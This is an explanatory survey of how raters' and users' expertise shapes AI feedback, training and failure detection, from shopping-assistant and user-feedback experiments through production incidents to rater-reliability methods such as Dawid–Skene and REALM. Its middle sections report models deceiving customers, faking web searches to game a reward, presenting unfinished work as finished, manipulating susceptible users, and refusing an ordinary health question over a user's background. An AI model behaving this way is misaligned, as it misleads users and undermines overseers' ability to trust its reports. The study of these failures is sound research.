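*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) applies this concern to a weak model that supervises a stronger one. It defines deception as the strong model going wrong on things it knows and the supervisor doesn't, after training introduces a conflicting goal. This is closer to a gap in expertise than the installation example is, because the supervisor lacks knowledge, not just a view of the log.

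### Shoppers who cannot check the product

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with real people that shows how little ratings can reveal when evaluators lack information. The researchers trained two versions of a small model, Llama-3-8B, as a shopping assistant that could see product features the customer could not. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave immediately after the conversation. The other learned from ratings that the simulated customer gave after finding out more about the result, such as whether a television had the resolution they wanted.

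Two hundred people then shopped with one of the two versions. They rated it after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

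People could hardly tell the two assistants apart when they gave their immediate ratings. Expertise in televisions would not have helped much, because customers could not see the feature, just as the cancer specialists could not see users' diaries.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, examined how the training had changed the assistant's answers. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of its answers before training and 84.5% after. When it could see that the product lacked the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also used the model's output probabilities to estimate how likely it considered each claim to be true. Training weakened the link between these estimates and what the model told customers more than it reduced the estimates' accuracy.

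### Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is

If developers know what evaluators can't see, they can try to allow for it in training. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that models the evaluator's beliefs. In four small cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour, this version found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these to luck. In the fourth, different true values would have produced exactly the same feedback, so no amount of feedback could have shown which behaviour was best. The method also requires developers to know what the evaluator believes, which they rarely do outside an example like the blank log.

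In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried the simpler approach of describing the evaluator in the prompt. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model one-digit addition problems, each with a user's answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while approving one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the imaginary evaluator's suggestibility, which each prompt stated. Afterwards, they told the model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a level that had not appeared in training.

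The model then approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with descriptions that didn't match the rewards. But the method worked in only six of nine training runs. The task was also far simpler than answering a specialist question, and the researchers knew exactly how unreliable each evaluator was because they had set the rewards themselves.

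### Models that treat susceptible users differently

Developers can also train models on ratings from users, who reveal much more about themselves than paid raters usually do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users.

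| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from travelling |
| Advice | The user is unsure about a harmful act, such as trying smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
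| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and still gave the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not directly indicate gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

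Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking setting, the filter removed the obvious failure but left a subtler one, as in the invented example at the start of this section. The model stopped making false claims about bookings but began discouraging users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

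Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original.

The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and real people may not reward harmful advice as readily as the simulated users did. They found similar behaviour in the larger Gemma-2 27B, so the result was not limited to one small model. They did not vary users' subject knowledge, and susceptible users are not necessarily non-experts. But people's questions often reveal how much they know, so in principle the same kind of training could make a model careful with a cardiologist and careless with a patient who would approve either answer. By contrast, paid raters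 are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only what works on average across them.

### What has appeared in production models

Several reports from 2025 and 2026 describe released models whose work looked better than it was, though few identify the cause. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 involved user ratings, but a later case came from a training bug that rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of web tools, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This "Calculator Hacking" made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. It could arise without any rater making a mistake, but the reward had the same weakness as a rater who sees only that the model used a tool.

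*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved on large tasks that were hard to check. The models often skipped difficult parts and presented the work as finished. If the user asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't. Other AI models that reviewed the work sometimes accepted its misleading descriptions, so runs that cheated could look better even when they achieved less.

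The writer had not seen these models tell clearly deliberate lies, but suspected that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded them for leaving out parts where a failure would show. This explanation fits the experiments, but it is a conjecture by someone who used the models on unusually difficult work.

Some of these problems have since become less common. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models, including a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the system card also describes six recurring kinds of failure across 886 internal sessions. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic could describe only failures that someone or something had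 detected, so these don't indicate how many others went unnoticed.

Some misbehaviour is still obvious. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often in tests, but so brazenly that it was easy to catch.

None of these reports compares a production model's false approval rate before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did with their small models. None describes a production model that behaves well with most users and badly with a susceptible few. This is only weak evidence that such models don't exist, since the standard tests Williams and colleagues used failed to reveal one.

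OpenAI also looks for unknown problems after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method in which reasoning models search users' responses for signs of failures. This method can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but only if users react to them.

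## What users' expertise does to usage records

A paid rater has to give a verdict, but a user who gets a bad answer can leave without reporting it. What a developer learns from a released model therefore depends on what users ask, which errors they notice and whether they report them. Expertise can affect all three, and the developer rarely knows how expert a user is.

### What users ask

Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, matched 583,043 opening prompts from its chat application with the job titles on users' résumés and found that people in different professions used models differently. If few pharmacists use a model, its logs will contain few of their questions, and a weakness in pharmacology could go unrecorded.

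The choice of questions can also change which model looks best. LMArena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena, rates models by users' votes on answers to their own prompts. In November 2025, it added a separate ranking for the most expert-level prompts, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert rankings as they stood on 1 December 2025. On general prompts, Grok 4.1 had a rating of 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1460, which on the standard Elo scale means Grok would win about 51% of direct comparisons. On expert prompts, Opus had 1545 and Grok had 1440, which means Opus would win about 65%.

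The rankings differed for many other models too. "Thinking" models, which reason before answering, had a median rating 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the median for other models was 9 points lower. Versions of GPT-4o were rated 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts.

LMArena attributes these differences to experts' higher standards. That may be partly right, but the site sorts votes by prompt and describes no test of voters' knowledge. Harder questions may also reveal differences that any attentive reader would notice, such as an answer that solves only half the problem. Asking non-experts to vote on the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

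### Answers that change with the user

The wording of a request can affect the quality of the answer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate Chinese users' writing requests into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 openly available models and scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. Each extra point on one of these qualities was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes, but requests with weaker vocabulary or organisation got answers with the same weaknesses.

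This effect is small and concerns fluency in English, not knowledge of a subject. A model scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55). But people new to a subject often lack its vocabulary, so they may get slightly worse answers as well as being less able to judge them.

Models may also respond to what users reveal about their education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short self-introduction from an imaginary user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,000 were science exam questions and the rest concerned common misconceptions. In one experiment, they changed only the education and country in these introductions. The table shows how often Claude 3 Opus answered the science questions correctly.

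| Self-introduction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% |
| American, little education | 91.7% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3% |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. The much smaller Llama 3-8B did worse on the science questions with every introduction, including those of highly educated users, so the extra text itself may have caused the drop.

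Claude refused some questions and answered others incorrectly. In another part of the study, a user who had described a simple life in a Russian village asked on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude declined to answer, partly because the question had nothing to do with the user's interests, which included fishing and old cars. It answered the same question correctly for other users. A user who is refused can't see that someone with a different background would have received an answer.

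Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which could teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated. The researchers did not test this explanation. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, models similarly learned to treat susceptible users differently, but those models trained directly on the users' ratings.

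The introductions in this experiment were caricatures that few people would give a chatbot, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, tested six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, with a wider range of self-descriptions. One described a casual Wikipedia reader who accepted biographical facts without checking them. Some of the models answered factual questions less accurately for users described as credulous or as having a low reading level. Newer models may behave differently, but they may also have more information about their users, since chatbots with memory can carry personal details between conversations.

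Usage records could easily hide a difference in how often a model fails educated and uneducated users. Claude failed to correctly answer 5.2% of the science questions from the educated Iranian user and 30.7% of those from the uneducated one, nearly six times as many. If educated users were six times as likely to notice and report a bad answer, both groups would make about the same number of complaints. A developer who compared the complaints would conclude that the model served both groups equally well.

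### Failures without complaints

Most records of failure depend on users reacting, but users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof identified in March 2026. These came from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors got free ChatGPT access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns. The table describes seven of them, and a conversation could fit more than one. The eighth was a catch-all category that they needed for only ten conversations.

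| Pattern | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without saying that anything is wrong |
| Silent mismatch | The model gives a plausible answer to a different question, and the user doesn't point this out |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false with confidence, and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted |
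| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same answer |
| Contradiction unravel | The model contradicts what it said earlier without admitting the change |
| Partial recovery | The user or model identifies a problem, but the correction is incomplete |

The walkaway, silent mismatch and confidence trap were the most common invisible failures, and each occurred more often than visible failures. Subject knowledge probably helps most against the confidence trap, because users can catch it only if they know the model's statement is false. Users mainly need to remember what they asked for to notice a silent mismatch. A user who walks away may have understood that the answer was useless, so more knowledge would not necessarily have led them to complain.

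Visible failures were especially associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to experts who can check the answers and tend to object when they find mistakes. But people who know little about programming also notice when a program crashes. Silent mismatches were common in creative writing. A developer who used complaints to decide what to fix would therefore tend to favour programming over writing, even if the model were equally bad at both.

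These figures depend on models' judgements. Three models first tagged each conversation for signs such as factual errors, missed requests and user frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then decided whether the conversation had failed, using only a summary of the tags. When GPT-5.4 did the same for 10,000 conversations, it agreed with Opus on 94% of the labels, but both models had read the same summaries. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49) on the earlier question of whether an answer contained a factual error. The 79% is therefore evidence that silence is common, but not an exact measure of how common it is.

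These conversations took place when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To see whether newer models fail the same way, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the messages again. The failure rate fell from 41.7% with the original models to less than 10% with the newer ones. The improvement was uneven. Sonnet made fewer unstated assumptions about what users wanted than the original models (10.0% of answers against 15.8%), but it more often gave users more than they had asked for (27.9% against 17.2%).

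Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which Potts and Sudhof take as a sign that the problem persists. This is weak evidence, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could object to them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative but may be overstated, because Opus was judging its own answers and those of models with similar abilities, and could have missed errors that it would make itself.

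### Why skilled users seem to have more problems

In April 2026, Potts and Sudhof examined how failures varied with users' skill at working with AI. They again used WildChat, sampling about 1,000 conversations a month from May 2023 to July 2025. They excluded two large groups of unusual conversations, one apparently from a chatbot in a game's group chat. This left 20,969 conversations.

The most skilled users had a failure in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. The least skilled had a failure in 24% of theirs, and only 12% of those were visible. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all conversations in which a developer could see a failure:

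$$0.64 \times 0.59 \approx 0.38 \qquad\qquad 0.24 \times 0.12 \approx 0.03$$

The table applies the same calculation to the other kinds of failure.

| Per 100 conversations | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 64 | 24 |
| Visible failure | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failure | 14 | 21 |
| Both kinds | 12 | Under 1 |

The most skilled users had 13 times as many visible failures as the least skilled, although their conversations failed less than three times as often. Conversations in which every failure was invisible were more common among the least skilled users, so a developer who tracked only complaints would mistake them for the most satisfied.

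This difference also affects which problems a developer sees. Highly skilled users were rare in the data. Suppose, for illustration, that they accounted for 5% of conversations and the least skilled users for the other 95%. The skilled users would then have 12% of the conversations with failures but 41% of those with visible failures. If the developer ranked problems by the number of complaints, the skilled users' problems would get more than three times the weight that their share of failures justifies.

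The most skilled users probably had more failures because they attempted harder tasks. When Potts and Sudhof controlled for task complexity, conversation length and subject area, skilled users were more likely than others to succeed, and their failures were still more likely to be visible. Greater complexity made failures less visible, so specialist work may produce fewer complaints than its difficulty would suggest.

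Part of the difference in visibility comes from how the researchers defined skill. A model rated users as more skilled if they showed habits such as refining answers over several attempts, and as less skilled if they passively accepted answers. A user who corrected a mistake would therefore tend to get a higher rating, and the same correction would make the failure visible. Adjusting statistically for complexity and length does not remove this overlap. A separate test of users' skill, taken before the conversations, would avoid it.

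Potts and Sudhof did not measure subject knowledge, so the 13-fold difference does not apply to domain experts. A cardiologist who rarely uses chatbots might recognise a wrong answer about heart disease at once and leave without comment. The conversation would look like an unskilled user's walkaway, and the developer would learn nothing from the cardiologist's expertise.

### When favourable ratings outweighed testers' doubts

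The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of a model that many users approved of but a few experts had doubts about. OpenAI says it made several changes at once, including a reward based on users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. Its measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to earn good ratings, then used the same kind of rating to check the result. If users enjoyed flattery, it would raise both the reward in training and the test result.

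Users who gave a thumbs-up to a warm, encouraging reply may have accurately reported that they liked it. The company's error was to treat many such ratings as evidence that the model was better overall. A rating of one pleasant reply also doesn't measure the effects of a model that keeps validating a person's doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions.

The expert testers who felt that something was off were experienced model designers who knew the company's written principles for model behaviour well. They were therefore skilled at evaluating models, which is different from knowing the subjects that users ask about. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy itself. A psychologist might have described the danger more precisely, but we can't tell from this case.

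The testers' unease was also hard to compare with the favourable results because OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk, however, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had contributed to the problem during training, and it helped reveal the problem after release, when far more people were using the model.

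The company later said it would add tests for sycophancy and be prepared to block a launch because of testers' concerns, even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. These changes make an expert's report more likely to affect the launch decision, but the expert still has to notice the problem.

### What a user's complaint is worth

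Users' complaints can be valuable even when their approval is misleading. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much a user's comment helps a model correct its answer. They took answers to 500 difficult questions, such as programming and maths problems, and had a model plant four kinds of error in them. One kind was a missing crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete only inactive users might lose its last few words and delete every user.

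A larger and a smaller model then revised the answers with or without a comment. The comments had three levels of detail, and the researchers tested the two less detailed levels on a sample of the answers.

| Comment on the answer | Larger model fixed the error | Smaller model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Says what is wrong | 93% | 66% |
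| Says how to fix it | 96% | 81% |

The most detailed comments helped most, and domain experts are more likely to be able to give them. But comments with no explanation also helped, especially with the smaller model. A user who feels that an answer is wrong but can't say why can still report something useful, much like OpenAI's testers.

The researchers also used 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations. With this feedback, the larger model resolved 89% of problems, up from 70%, and the smaller model resolved 53%, up from 26%. Before the experiment, a model had removed comments that reflected only one user's preferences, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, and kept just under half of the comments.

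The results from real conversations are less certain than those from the planted errors. The researchers knew what was wrong with each answer in the planted-error experiment, but for real conversations they relied on a model to judge whether the revision had dealt with the user's comment. If a user objected to a correct statement and the revision changed it to suit the user, the judge could count this as a success. Agreement was weak when a person checked a sample of the judge's decisions (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors).

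The models in these experiments revised an answer after seeing a comment but were not trained on the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. They also found that model judges often failed to prefer the corrected answer, which could lead a developer to underestimate what users contribute. Every trial with feedback started with a comment, so the results don't cover failures that users never mention.

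Users have an advantage over paid raters because they know why they asked the question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that this makes users the best judges of answers to their own questions. But nobody checks how carefully users vote, and a user might click on either answer just to continue the conversation.

Cai and Li propose detecting careless users by showing people answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model would win among fully attentive users, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

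$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If μ is 70%, a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, and one who chooses it 50% of the time has an attentiveness of zero.

In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for every user. But LMArena's ratings imply that Opus 4.5 would beat Grok 4.1 in about 65% of comparisons on expert prompts and only 49% on general ones. If a developer set μ at 65%, a perfectly careful user who asked general questions would seem to be choosing at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails. Even then, the method measures how careful users are, and a careful user can still prefer a polished wrong answer.

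### Failures that only a reader noticed

Developers can also look for silent failures by using the product themselves. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, including a daily digest, and sent the results to its owner. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automatic checks showed nothing wrong. Someone reading the output as a user found about 70% of them. The system's 4,286 software tests kept passing through most of the incidents.

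In one incident, a faulty character in some text caused a request to fail, and the system saved the error message as if it were information for the digest. A language model then turned the message into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The crisis was invented, but the analysis looked like any other item in the digest.

Another digest announced a new release of the owner's own software project, but the release had never happened. The version number came from the project's internal list of changes. The owner knew what the project had released, but an outsider would have had little reason to doubt the announcement. The owner also reported failures that took much less knowledge to notice, remarking that "this digest looks shallow" and complaining that the previous day's analysis had not arrived.

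Wu included only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the 70% does not show that readers are generally better than tests at finding faults. Failures that nobody has noticed are also absent from the study. The study covers a single system whose designer, operator and main user were the same person. Ordinary users would know less about how the system should behave and have less reason to investigate a strange result.

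The automatic checks could also give false reassurance. At one point, 67 of them had run no code for months, and the system had counted every one as a pass. The longest failure was an external backup that did not work for 60 days. The operating system was blocking both the backup and some of the tools Wu used to investigate it. Those tools returned empty results, which looked normal.

Wu began setting aside 30 minutes a week to use the assistant without writing any code, and these sessions kept revealing more silent failures than the automatic checks did. Automatic checks became much more useful once someone had found a failure. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them, but the checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring.

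## Weighting feedback by expertise

In the earlier voting example, a polished wrong answer won because experts cast only a tenth of the votes. Experts chose the right answer 90% of the time and non-experts 35%. A developer who can't hire more experts could count each expert's vote several times. If an expert's vote has weight *w*, the right answer wins when

$$0.10\,w\,(0.90-0.10) > 0.90\,(0.65-0.35)$$

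The left side is the experts' net support for the right answer, and the right side is the non-experts' net support for the wrong one. So an expert's vote must count more than 0.27/0.08 ≈ 3.4 times as much as a non-expert's.

This assumes that the developer knows who the experts are. If half of the people labelled as experts are really non-experts, the labelled group chooses the right answer only 62.5% of the time. With that group at 10% of the raters, as in the table, the weight has to exceed 10.8.

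| Share of labelled experts who are genuine | How often the labelled group is right | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 3.4 |
| 75% | 76% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 10.8 |
| 30% | 51.5% | 90 |
| Under 27% | Under 50% | No weight is enough |

Large weights also make the result noisier, because it depends on fewer people. The usual measure is the effective number of votes, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*². If a tenth of the raters have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, 1,000 votes are about as informative as 330 equally weighted ones. How the developer decides who is an expert therefore matters a great deal.

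### Credentials

The easiest way to gauge people's expertise is to ask about their degree, job or skills. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested one such label on a linguistics task. Seventy-three people each classified the form of "they" in 48 Reddit comments as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. Hartmann scored the answers against an answer key, after checking that a colleague with expertise in linguistics mostly agreed with it (a kappa of 0.83).

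| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowd workers. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site, Prolific, had not made clear that "English language" meant linguistics. The result is therefore evidence against relying on the label, but weak evidence about whether knowing linguistics helps. A developer who hired "English language experts" from this site and tripled the weight of their votes would have added noise without any benefit.

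The students did better than the crowd workers, even though English was the students' second language and all the crowd workers were native speakers. The students' teachers had already seen their work, so grades may be a better credential than self-reported expertise on a profile. However, there were only seven students, and the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104). Two of the seven also had an advantage because they had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

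### Questions with known answers

Developers can also measure expertise directly by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. In the voting example, suppose every rater gets ten specialist questions and must answer at least seven correctly to count as an expert. About 99% of the experts would pass, but only about 3% of the non-experts would. Because there are nine times as many non-experts, they would still make up roughly a fifth of those who passed.

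The test has to contain the kind of error the developer is worried about. Ten easy questions, or ten on another subject, would let nearly everyone through.

Hartmann also selected people by performance. After excluding those who did worse than chance on comments that made sense only in the context of the discussion, Hartmann kept the more accurate half of the rest. This left 20 people, 18 of them crowd workers, with an average accuracy of 78.5%. So the crowd included capable people whom the skill label had missed. Some of the improvement is automatic, however, because Hartmann used the same annotations in selecting the group and in measuring its accuracy, so a fair estimate would require testing the group on new comments.

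Answer keys can also be wrong. Hartmann's instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but classed statements about all members of a group as generic. Many participants called the two words generic, often because of the second rule. Before Hartmann revised the categories, a participant who noticed the inconsistency and reasoned sensibly about it would have lost marks.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

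Often the correct answers aren't known. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied this problem in patient records, where the people recording a patient's details make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable, and showed how to estimate each person's error rates from the records alone.

Their method gives every rater a table of error rates, *C*. The entry *C*ₜₖ is the probability that the rater answers *k* when the truth is *t*. If the developer knew the right answers, filling in these tables would be simple counting, and if the developer knew the tables, working out the likely answers would be simple too. The method alternates between the two:

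1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as each option's share of the votes.
2. Estimate every rater's error rates as if that guess were correct.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write out the steps for preference data. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be rater *j*'s vote on comparison *i*, let π*ₜ* be how common truth *t* is overall, and let γ*ᵢₜ* be the current probability that *t* is the truth for comparison *i*. Step 3 is then Bayes' rule:

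$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Step 2 counts votes, but each comparison counts only in proportion to γ:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk} \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}(y_{ij}=k)}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{it}$$

The sums for rater *j* run over the comparisons that rater judged, and *N* is the total number of comparisons.

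Suppose one rater is currently estimated to be right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The 90% rater picks B and the other two pick A. The odds in favour of B are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so B is 80% likely to be right even though most raters picked A. When the raters' accuracies are next estimated, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the 90% rater and 0.2 for each of the others.

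Each round raises the probability of the observed votes under the model or leaves it unchanged. The procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", is only sure to reach a solution that small changes can't improve, so a bad starting guess can lead to a bad result.

Huang and colleagues applied it to 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, some of them domain experts. They used the inferred preferences to train small models, giving less weight to comparisons on which reliable raters disagreed. Llama-3-8B trained this way won 46.6% of its comparisons on a benchmark of hard user requests, against 43.7% with ordinary training. Most other results also improved, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on the same benchmark. These win rates measure how good answers look to the benchmark's judge, so they can't show whether the method made the models more accurate on specialist questions.

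A majority vote may be enough when the raters are fairly good and make different mistakes. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's method with 10 to 20 such raters. In the pronoun study, the majority vote of the students and self-declared experts was 86.2% accurate, well above the average accuracy of either group.

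### When most raters share an error

Estimates based on agreement become unreliable when most raters make the same mistake. The voting example shows why, assuming that every question is like the one in it and that raters err independently.

For a rater who is right with probability *a*, let *e* = 2*a* − 1. This is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for someone tossing a coin, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. For any two raters, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their *e* values. An expert (*e* = 0.8) and a non-expert (*e* = −0.3) therefore have a score of −0.24, and two non-experts have a score of 0.09. The developer can observe these scores and solve for the expert:

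$$e_{\text{expert}}^2 = \frac{(-0.24)(-0.24)}{0.09} = 0.64, \qquad e_{\text{expert}} = \pm 0.8$$

Either the expert is right 90% of the time and the non-experts 35% of the time, or the expert is right 10% of the time and the non-experts 65% of the time. Both versions fit the votes equally well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes this ambiguity, which more votes of the same kind don't remove.

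If the developer starts Dawid and Skene's method from the majority vote, it will usually settle on the wrong version. The expert would then have an estimated accuracy of 10%, so the method would treat the expert's vote for B as strong evidence for A instead of just giving it less weight. If the developer uses questions with known answers to identify the right version, they have to be questions that non-experts tend to get wrong.

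Other methods resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the majority is right. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison, rather than each rater, a reliability score, which requires assuming that most comparisons are reliable. On a question where 59.5% of the votes are for the wrong answer, the experts' votes would look unreliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their own consistency, for example whether they give the same verdict when asked again later or shown the answers in a different order. This would identify raters who are careless or have no real opinion, but not those who have firmly held a mistaken belief for years.

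Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training the model itself. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among *K* options:

$$\Pr(\text{rater gives label } y) = \beta\, m(y) + (1-\beta)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

Here *m*(*y*) is the probability that the model gives to label *y*, and β, between 0 and 1, is the rater's expertise. If a rater's labels consistently fit the model's predictions, training raises that rater's β and the labels have more influence. Otherwise β falls towards zero, and the model mostly stops learning from that rater.

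The researchers tested this on four sets of real labels and five sets of simulated ones. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model on all four real sets and two of the simulated ones, after training on labels from several raters per item.

| Task | All labels, unweighted | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia (real) | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
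| Toxic comments on Wikipedia (real) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Opinions in film reviews (real) | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (real) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Basic science, four options (simulated) | 44.9% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| Physical common sense, two options (simulated) | 48.1% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 64.8% |

The gains on real labels are probably larger than a developer would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, which made the pools unusually mixed. The method made almost no difference on the emotion labels, which came from trained raters of similar quality. None of the real tasks required specialist knowledge.

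The simulated rows show the identification problem, with one rater who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method learned from the wrong consensus and did worse than random guessing on both tasks. REALM did much better, probably because the model had learned something about these subjects before the experiment, so the reliable rater's answers fitted its predictions better. If this is the reason, the advantage would disappear on a subject where the model has learned the same misconception as the non-experts.

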